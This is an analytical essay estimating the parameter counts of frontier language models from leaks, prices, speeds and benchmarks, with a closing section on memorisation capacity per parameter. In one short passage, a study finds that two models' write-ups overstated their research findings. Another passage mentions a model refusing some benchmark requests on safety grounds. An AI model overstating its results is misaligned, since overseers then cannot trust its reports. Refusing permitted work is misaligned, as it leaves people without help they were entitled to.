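The figure for GPT-4 dates from the summer of 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) attributes the first version to George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, who in June described GPT-4 as eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, wrote that he might have heard the same.

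In July 2023, Patel and Wong described GPT-4 in detail, citing "many sources", in a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. The details were for paying subscribers but soon leaked on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which processed each token.

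The two accounts give nearly the same total, just under 1.8 trillion parameters, but different layouts (8 × 220 billion and 16 × 111 billion). Two people may have seen the design, or a single rumour may have changed as it spread. Chintala guessed that people in the field were passing such information around, so the accounts may well share a source. The figure is plausible and forecasters use it widely, but it comes from a leak, and OpenAI made no statement at the time.

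### Inferring size from speed and price

By late 2024 the newest closed models were faster and cheaper than GPT-4. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) concluded that they were also about a tenth of its size.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
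| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

A model's speed is a clue to its size because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory each time it generates a token. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read per second, therefore limits how fast a large model can generate text. Patel and Wong considered a dense model with a trillion parameters on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so all eight read about 27 terabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 2 terabytes, and the server can read it about 13 times a second. That is too slow for the fastest readers, who they estimate need about 33 tokens per second. They put the practical limit for such a server at around 300 billion parameters.

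The same calculation can also give an upper limit on a model's size from its speed. At 100 tokens per second, GPT-4o takes a hundredth of a second for each token. If it runs on eight H200 chips, which each read 4.8 terabytes per second, the chips can read 384 gigabytes in that time, enough for 384 billion parameters at one byte each. If other work, such as reading stored data about the earlier conversation, takes half of that time, the limit falls to about 190 billion.

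A model's generation speed is some guide to its total parameters as well as its active ones, because a busy server generates tokens for many users at once. Together, those tokens use most of the model's experts, so the server has to read most of the model at every step.

A provider could get around the limit by spreading a larger model over more chips, but at some point it could no longer offer the same speed at the same price and make a profit. Erdil assumed that an H200 costs $3 an hour, so eight cost $24. At $10 per million tokens, the provider has to sell 2.4 million tokens an hour to cover that, or 667 per second. Seven users at 100 tokens per second each would be enough. With 64 chips, the cost rises to $192 an hour and the provider needs about 53 users at once. The chips also spend more time exchanging data, so eight times as many chips do not give eight times the speed.

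Erdil used a more detailed model of these costs to compare GPT-4 with smaller versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It also depends on the leaked size of GPT-4. The simple calculation above gives a similar answer without using the leak, but the agreement is weak evidence because assuming 16 chips instead of eight would have doubled that calculation's result.

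The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Erdil thought that a very well optimised system might serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money, so these were consistent with any size up to about 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil arrived at 400 billion by assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost, and because Sonnet hardly slowed down on very long texts.

Open models provided firmer evidence that a model smaller than GPT-4 could be better. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion, beat the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmark scores.

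### Why models shrank, and why Erdil expected growth

If the earlier trend had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil gave four main reasons why they did not.

One reason for smaller models was the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. A company that trains a model and rarely runs it cares mostly about the cost of training. Once millions of people use the model, running it costs more, and the company can save money by training a smaller model on more data than would otherwise be efficient. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B, which took far more computation to train than Llama 2 70B but was the same size. Companies also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs or internal workings of a larger one. Erdil thought both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably been made this way.

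Another reason was a correction to the scaling laws, formulas for how a model improves with size and data. The laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which favoured smaller models and more text for the same computation.

Another reason is that models had begun to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, it has to be fast, which favours a small model. The last reason is that developers had begun to train on synthetic data, text that other models use a lot of computation to generate. This let developers put more computation into training without making the model larger.

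Companies shrank their models to save money, and a model with 10 trillion parameters might still have been more capable. But the cheaper models were also better than GPT-4, so improving capability in those years did not require larger models.

Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last. He argued that the change in scaling laws could happen only once, that demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again, and that better chips would make larger models affordable. He gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 percent chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

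### Musk's figures for Grok and Claude

Elon Musk has given more figures than any other head of a leading AI company, including some for Grok, which is made by his own company, xAI (now operating as SpaceXAI). According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk announced at an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4. That puts both earlier models at 3 trillion, above the leaked figure for GPT-4. Erdil had expected the next generation of models to exceed that figure.

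The company then replaced Grok 4, which had 3 trillion parameters, with smaller models. Musk put Grok 4.20 at 0.5 trillion parameters. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) quotes him as saying that Grok 4.5 was based on a new foundation model with 1.5 trillion.

In April 2026 Musk also announced that the company's Colossus II data centre was training seven models, including two much larger ones with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Neither is known to have led to a released model. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August. Grok 5, however, has missed its planned early 2026 release. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that on 10 November Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5 and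 suggested that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. It was still unreleased in early December, and Musk had not made clear which of the two runs would become Grok 5.

Musk said that Sonnet and Opus, models made by his competitor Anthropic, have 1 trillion and 5 trillion parameters. These figures are exactly two and ten times the size of Grok 4.20, which suggests that they are rounded. Musk may have heard them from people who had worked at Anthropic, or he may have guessed from prices, as outsiders do. He also had a reason to make rivals' models sound large, because that makes Grok look efficient.

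Prices allow a rough check of Musk's figure. Axios' *Scoop* on the launch of Grok 4.5 lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. If price rose in proportion to size, Opus would have 3.75 trillion parameters based on input prices and 6.25 trillion based on output prices. Musk's figure of 5 trillion is halfway between the two.

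Price does not follow size closely, so it is weak evidence of how large a closed model is. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the prices of large open-weight models, whose sizes are known, and found no simple relation between price and total parameters. Prices also differed among models with similar numbers of active parameters. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but cost only about three times as much to run.

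### Claude's training compute

Anthropic has not published Claude's size, but in December 2026 it disclosed information about Claude's training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that outside estimates of this compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Because this statement comes from the developer, it is stronger evidence than the estimates it corrects. It also fits an earlier correction recorded by Willison (2025), in which Anthropic told a writer who had covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

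Outsiders often estimate a model's size and training compute together, so an error in one tends to carry over to the other. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, revised both estimates for the Opus 4 models in a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had guessed from prices that the models had 650 billion active parameters and had trained on 120 tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training would have taken about 3e26 FLOP, well over Anthropic's figure. Nesov's new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which comes to about 7e25 FLOP. Nesov assumes eight total parameters for every active one, so the estimated total falls from 5.2 trillion, close to Musk's figure, to 3.6 trillion.

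However, the price of Opus had not changed, even though a smaller model should be cheaper to run. To keep Anthropic's profit margin realistic, Nesov had to assume that the company's chips work at about 40 percent of their maximum rate instead of 60 to 70 percent. Outsiders cannot observe that rate, so the same price was compatible with both sizes, and only a statement from Anthropic favoured the smaller one.

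Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has driven most of the recent growth in capability. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments and producing training data require so much of it.

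### GPT-6, Mythos and Fable

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published parameter counts for GPT-6 or for Claude Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models. Both companies published their models' pretraining loss in November and December 2026. This measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to carry out tasks. A lower loss can come from a larger model, more data or better methods, so it does not reveal a model's size. The companies also measure loss on different data (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026), so the figures for GPT-6 and Claude cannot be compared directly.

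机器之心's account ranks Anthropic's newest models from smallest to largest as Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. By this ranking, Fable is larger than Opus, but by an unknown amount. Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the year's models, so Mythos and Fable could have been trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, and considers 3e26 FLOP possible for the first version of Fable 5. Under Nesov's other assumptions for Opus, a training run of that size would produce a model with about 0.9 trillion active parameters and 7.3 trillion in total, though this is guesswork.

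Another method infers a model's size from what it remembers. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses well-known texts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses facts.

### Whether a closed model could be near brain scale

A company could be keeping a far larger model secret, though Kaplan's figure makes this unlikely for most Claude models. A model with 3e14 parameters that used the same share of them per token as Kimi K3 would have about 11 trillion active parameters. With 1e26 FLOP, it could be trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, which is a tenth of the number Kimi K2 was trained on and one token for every 200 parameters. It would be undertrained for its size, like Alibaba's M6.

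Cost is an obstacle for any company that wants to sell a brain-scale model. Erdil estimated in 2024 that a version of GPT-4 with about 100 trillion parameters, the low end of brain scale, could run on the hardware of the time at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. At 15 tokens per second that is $162 an hour, comparable to hiring a skilled person. Opus 4.8 costs $25 per million output tokens, 1/120 as much. Newer chips and sparser designs have surely lowered Erdil's figure, but it would have to fall a great deal for a model of that size to sell at today's prices. Erdil guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would win most customers by reasoning for longer, though he did not want readers to give this guess much weight.

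Chip memory would allow somewhat larger models than companies are known to train. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that developers could train and run models of 40 trillion parameters on Nvidia's current racks of linked chips. The commenter thinks they hold back because such models would be slow and expensive, and because they have little experience even with models of 5 to 10 trillion. The commenter takes Musk's announcement as evidence for this, since xAI competes mainly on scale and would have aimed higher than 10 trillion if its rivals had. This reasoning holds only if Musk knows roughly what rivals are doing.

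Estimates for released closed models range from about 200 billion to several trillion parameters, and the largest training run a developer has announced is for a model with 10 trillion. Even that model would be one-thirtieth the size of the 2020 estimate of 3e14 and a tenth of the lowest common synapse count, 1e14. Opus would reach 1e14 only if Musk's figure were 20 times too low, and when Anthropic has corrected outside estimates of its training compute, it has said they were too high.

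## What models far below brain scale can do

Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundredth of the size the 2020 forecast estimated. On many tests of expert work, they score close to the best closed models, and on some they score higher.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro on expert work

The table compares each Kimi model with whichever closed model did best in the same set of results. Moonshot AI published the scores for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The scores for K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, are from 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Most scores are percentages, but GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 125 points means winning about two comparisons out of three.

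| Test | Kind of work | Kimi model | Kimi score | Best closed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | K3 | 93.5 | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Specialist academic questions | K3 | 43.5 | 53.3 (Claude Fable 5) |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | K3 | 67.5 | 73.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work | K3 | 1668 | 1760 (Claude Fable 5) |
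| AA-Briefcase | Office work with large sets of files | K3 | 1548 | 1583 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Specialist academic questions | K3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 67.7 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computer tasks done by typed command | K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 66.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Professional work | K3.1 Pro | 1846 | 1866 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office work with large sets of files | K3.1 Pro | 1678 | 1803 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
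| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | K3.1 Pro | 38.1 | 68.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Program Bench | Building whole programs | K3.1 Pro | 31.5 | 65.0 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading models. All six in Moonshot's comparison scored between 91 and 94.1 percent. Harder tests show larger gaps. On Program Bench, K3.1 Pro scored less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi K3 led the same comparison on that test in July with 77.8 percent, but by October even newer models scored lower. The test or its scoring must therefore have become harder, and the easier version had apparently hidden a real difference.

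In one of the longer tasks Moonshot describes, Kimi K3 reproduced a known result in astrophysics, a set of relations between the properties of very dense stars. It read and compared more than 20 papers, tested over 300 candidate equations for how matter in these stars behaves, found inconsistencies in published formulas and wrote more than 3,000 lines of code. This took about two hours, and Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would have needed one to two weeks. This is clearly expert work, although Moonshot chose the example and reproducing a result is easier than discovering one.

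The comparisons in the table are imperfect. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself and used different supporting software for different models. In some tests, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered when Claude Fable 5 refused a request on safety grounds, which may have lowered Fable's scores.

The Kimi models do less well in independent tests, though their results are still strong. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis gives the model 55 points on an index of ten tests, where the median for similar models is 27. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index in early December. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions.

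In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis said Kimi K3 might score higher than Fable 5 on their combined set of tests, yet they still preferred Fable for daily use. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the tests, since developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test.

### The lag between open and closed models

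In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months, on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For comparison, the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.

That finding predates Kimi K3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at five points on 1 September, after K3 came out. Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can handle. This measure comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model fails half the time. That length was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

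Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for individual models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each one's score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its parameters came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Amazon Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

These lags put an upper limit on the size needed for a given level of performance, even if nobody outside the closed companies knows how large their models are. K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about two months earlier, so 2.8 trillion parameters are enough for that score, whatever the size of Fable 5.1. Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, matched a slightly lower score that Claude Fable 5 had reached about six months earlier.

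The argument covers only the abilities the tests measure, and open models are further behind in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Companies with closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A longer lag would make the limit apply to an older frontier but would not raise the number of parameters.

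A more serious complication is that open developers may have had help from larger models. Cloutier and colleagues mention distillation as one way rivals catch up. If K3.1 Pro learned some of its abilities this way, its success shows that 2.8 trillion parameters can hold those abilities, but not that a model of that size could have acquired them without a larger teacher. However, the teachers were probably also far below brain scale, if the estimates for closed models are even roughly right.

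### Mathematical results from models of undisclosed size

Closed models have gone further in mathematics than any open-weight model. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The sizes of the models involved are undisclosed.

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into a sphere can be matched to it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed counterexamples, and the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI has not disclosed this model's size either.

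Specialists had failed to solve either problem for decades, so these results are strong evidence of what AI can do. They are weaker evidence of how large a model must be to do it, because the size of OpenAI's internal model is unknown. If it is no larger than the 10-trillion-parameter model that Musk announced, research mathematics at the highest level does not require 3e14 parameters. But an unreleased model can be too expensive to sell, and it has no public price or speed from which to estimate its size.

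### The densing law

Models also now need fewer parameters to reach the same scores. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, has 35 billion total parameters, of which 3 billion are active. It scores 145 on Epoch AI's index, 19 points more than the original GPT-4, which had about 50 times as many parameters if the leaked figure is right.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure how fast smaller models are catching up with larger ones. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3.

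They calculated the effective size in three steps:

1. They trained six small reference models, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which here measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions: L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β). N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The loss falls as either N or D grows.
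2. Such small models mostly do no better than guessing on the tests themselves. The team therefore used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that links loss to test score.
3. To find the effective size of any other model, they used the curve to turn its test score into a loss. They then solved the formula for N, with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens.

The team applied this method to 29 open-weight models released from February 2023 onward, using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, the earliest, had a density below 0.1. Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density achieved by each date followed an exponential trend:

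ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density so far, t is time in days, and A is about 0.007. Density doubles every ln(2) ÷ A ≈ 99 days, or about 3.3 months. The team later published the law in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with data up to April 2025. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives that version's doubling time as 3.5 months.

At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls a hundredfold in just under two years. There are good reasons not to apply the law to everything a transformative model has to do, but if it did hold that broadly, even a correct estimate of 300 trillion parameters in 2020 would soon have been out of date.

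Much of the increase in density came from training on more and better text. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The method assumes that every reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, so it counts the benefit of a newer model's extra text as if it came from extra size. The results are still evidence that small models can do more than people thought, but developers can continue these gains this way only while they have more useful text to add.

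The method also becomes unstable for strong models. A reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens cannot reach a loss below bD^(−β), however many parameters it has. As a model's loss approaches that floor, its effective size rises towards infinity, so a small difference in test scores becomes a huge difference in density. The S-shaped curve makes this worse because it is nearly flat close to the maximum score.

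Small models set most of the trend. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open models of its time, was not among the densest. The law therefore describes models with a few billion parameters catching up with somewhat larger ones. Nobody has a well-trained model of 300 trillion parameters to compare with one of 3 trillion. Of the compressed models the team examined, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the larger model it was made from.

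Xiao and colleagues themselves note that some developers train on material that resembles the tests, which inflates the scores, and that the doubling time depends on the choice of tests and reference models. They also left out post-trained models, so the law does not cover the reasoning models that do expert work today. The law fails for obscure facts, where *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no gain per parameter over time.

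### Long reasoning as a substitute for size

A model can do more computation without more parameters if it writes more before answering. Each token passes through the network's layers once, which limits the computation per token. But the model's output becomes part of its input, so later tokens can build on earlier ones. To multiply two six-digit numbers, for example, a model can write down each partial product and then add them up, using the same parameters at every step. A much larger network might get the answer in one pass.

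DeepSeek turned its 671-billion-parameter model V3, which had roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, into a reasoning model, R1, without making it larger. Cloutier and colleagues compared R1 with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on a harder set of tests, scaled so that the best result of the period was 100. R1, released just a few months after o1, scored only 12.1 points lower.

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and performs about two operations with each of them per token, or 2.1e11 FLOP. At Cotra's rate of three tokens per subjective second, that is about 6e11 FLOP per subjective second. This is 16,000 times less than the 2020 forecast's central figure of 1e16, and within the range of 1e11 to 1e12 that Cotra thought quite unlikely to be enough.

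Now suppose that Kimi K3 writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem:

50,000 tokens × 104 billion parameters × 2 FLOP ≈ 1e16 FLOP

This is what the forecast allotted to a single subjective second. A person would need about 4.6 hours to get through 50,000 tokens at three per second. The model does not have to keep to a human pace, though. At 77 tokens per second, the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for K3.1 Pro, it would take about 11 minutes. (The calculation leaves out the extra work of looking back over earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.)

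Reasoning on this scale is affordable with current models. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $2.11 per task to test K3.1 Pro. At $10 per million output tokens, that would buy about 210,000 tokens per task if all of it went on output. The model generated 150 million tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 87 million across models.

Long reasoning closes only part of the gap in computation between models and the brain. By Cotra's central estimate, a human brain performs 3.6e18 FLOP in an hour, about 350 times as much as Kimi K3 uses to write 50,000 tokens. If those tokens can replace an hour of an expert's work, the model does that work with less computation as well as fewer parameters.

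Extra reasoning takes time and money. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. A model also cannot work out an arbitrary fact it never learned, such as the date of a minor battle, however long it reasons. It can look the fact up if it has the right tools, which may partly explain why Kimi K3 scored 56 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 43.5 percent without them.

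### What current models still fail at

Even the best models fail at much expert work. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 met 56 percent of the grading criteria and Kimi K3 met 51 percent. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

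Models do worse when they have to devise the central idea themselves. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models, each with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models had the advantage of already knowing about the method, and they did better but still did not fully solve the task.

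If a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can do a task, that task does not require a larger model. But its successes do not show that models of this size can learn to do the tasks it still fails. A transformative model would probably have to do original research and carry out long projects with little supervision. Models have begun to do some of this, but nobody knows whether a model of Kimi K3's size could do all of it.

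The failures do not show that more parameters are needed, either, because a model may fail because of its training, its tools or the time it has. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training. The score rose from 56 to 61 percent on an internal test of long programming tasks, and from 56 to 70 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A shortage of parameters therefore did not cause the failures that K3.1 Pro overcame. The success rate of OpenAI's models on research tasks of two to four hours also rose, from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, but OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes, so outsiders cannot tell whether larger models contributed.

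## Experiments on how much a parameter can store

Better training can improve a model of fixed size only up to a point, because its parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. Researchers have measured that limit by training small models on data whose information content they knew exactly. Most of their results fall between half a bit and four bits per parameter.

### Counting knowledge in bits

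A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of n equally likely options takes log2(n) bits. A birthday is one of 365 days, so it contains log2(365) ≈ 8.5 bits.

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can also measure partial knowledge. A model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday gives the right day a probability of 1/365. If training raises that to 1/2, the model is still one bit short of certainty, so it has stored 7.5 of the 8.5 bits. A model with 4,250 parameters that gave the right birthday a probability of 1 for each of 1,000 people would store 8,500 bits, or 2 bits per parameter.

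### Two bits per parameter

The best-known measurement comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, picked each person's details at random from fixed lists, and wrote them up as six-sentence biographies, varying the wording and order of the sentences. Because the details were random, a model could reliably reproduce them only by storing them.

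| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| All six | 2.1e14 combinations | 47.6 |

A model also has to learn which names exist. With 160 million possible names and 1 million people, that adds log2(160), or 7.3 bits, per person. The total is about 55 bits per person, or 55 million bits in all. A model with 27.5 million parameters that learned all this information would store 2 bits per parameter.

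Real models learn some details only partly, so the count uses their predictions:

R = [N × log2(N₀ ÷ e^p₁) + N × log2(S₀ ÷ e^p₂)] ÷ P

- R is the number of bits per parameter, and P is the number of parameters.
- N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of details.
- p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses on names and on details. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

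If a model assigns probability 1 to every correct detail, p₂ is 0 and the model scores the full 47.6 bits per person. If it guesses at random, e^p₂ equals S₀ and it scores 0. The words around the facts, such as "was born on", do not count toward the score. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small terms, any model that predicts random facts must hold at least as many bits in its parameters as it scores.

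They trained models of between 1 million and 500 million parameters, mostly in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2, and showed them each fact 1,000 times. At every data size, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all the facts when this required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Whether a network was deep or wide made little difference, and other common designs gave about the same result.

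Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the models could use what they had stored, by training them to answer questions about half of the people and then asking about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of the facts they had memorised, although accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2 in models filled to capacity.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the non-overlapping content of the textbooks at under 16 billion, so the claim holds if the text averages less than about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Their own sample biography has 47.6 bits of facts in 54 words, or about 0.9 bits per word. The estimate is therefore not absurd for text that often repeats itself, but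 they did not measure the knowledge in either source. It also covers only facts, and storing the exact wording would take far more bits.

### Repetition, poor data and mixtures of experts

A model must be trained on a fact many times to store it this efficiently. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Any statement of the fact counts as an exposure, so a single pass through a large collection of web pages may include a million exposures to the capital of the United States and only one to the date of a minor battle.

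Poor data can reduce what a model stores by much more. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it had without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, it came within a factor of 1.3 of that junk-free amount. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm.

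Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage also helped, reducing the loss in storage capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned during training, with no advance information about the marker, that the text after it was worth storing. Web addresses might serve the same purpose in real training data by distinguishing Wikipedia from less reliable sites.

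In a mixture-of-experts model, nearly all the parameters can store facts, even though only a few are active at once. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token. These models stored about 1.5 bits per total parameter, only 1.3 times less than ordinary models. If only the active parameters had stored facts, capacity would have fallen by a factor of 11. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* finds that recall of facts in real models also follows total parameters rather than active ones.

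### Random strings and the figure of 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings in *How much can language models memorize?* (2025). No part of a random string helps predict the rest, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it.

Suppose a string records 100 coin flips. Without a model, it takes 100 bits to write down. If a trained model gives the correct result of each flip a probability of 0.9, each flip takes log2(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The whole string then takes about 15 bits, so the model has memorised the other 85. The total memorised across all the training strings rises as the training set grows, then levels off at the model's capacity.

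Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated that they could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised this capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra space held no memorised data.

On real text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. As the training set grew beyond that point, they memorised less of each passage and began to generalise, learning patterns that also held for text they had never seen. A plausible reason is that shared patterns take less space to store. A model that cannot store a million sentences can still predict them fairly well if it learns the grammar they share.

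### Why the figures differ

The 2-bit figure includes only facts that a model connects to the right name, while the 3.6-bit figure includes everything a model can reproduce from a random string. A model trained on biographies also has to learn how English sentences express those facts, which takes up parameters but isn't counted.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on a single fixed biography per person. These models memorised the text but could answer almost no questions about it, and they stored slightly less than 2 bits per parameter. So raw memorisation does not always give a higher figure than retrievable facts.

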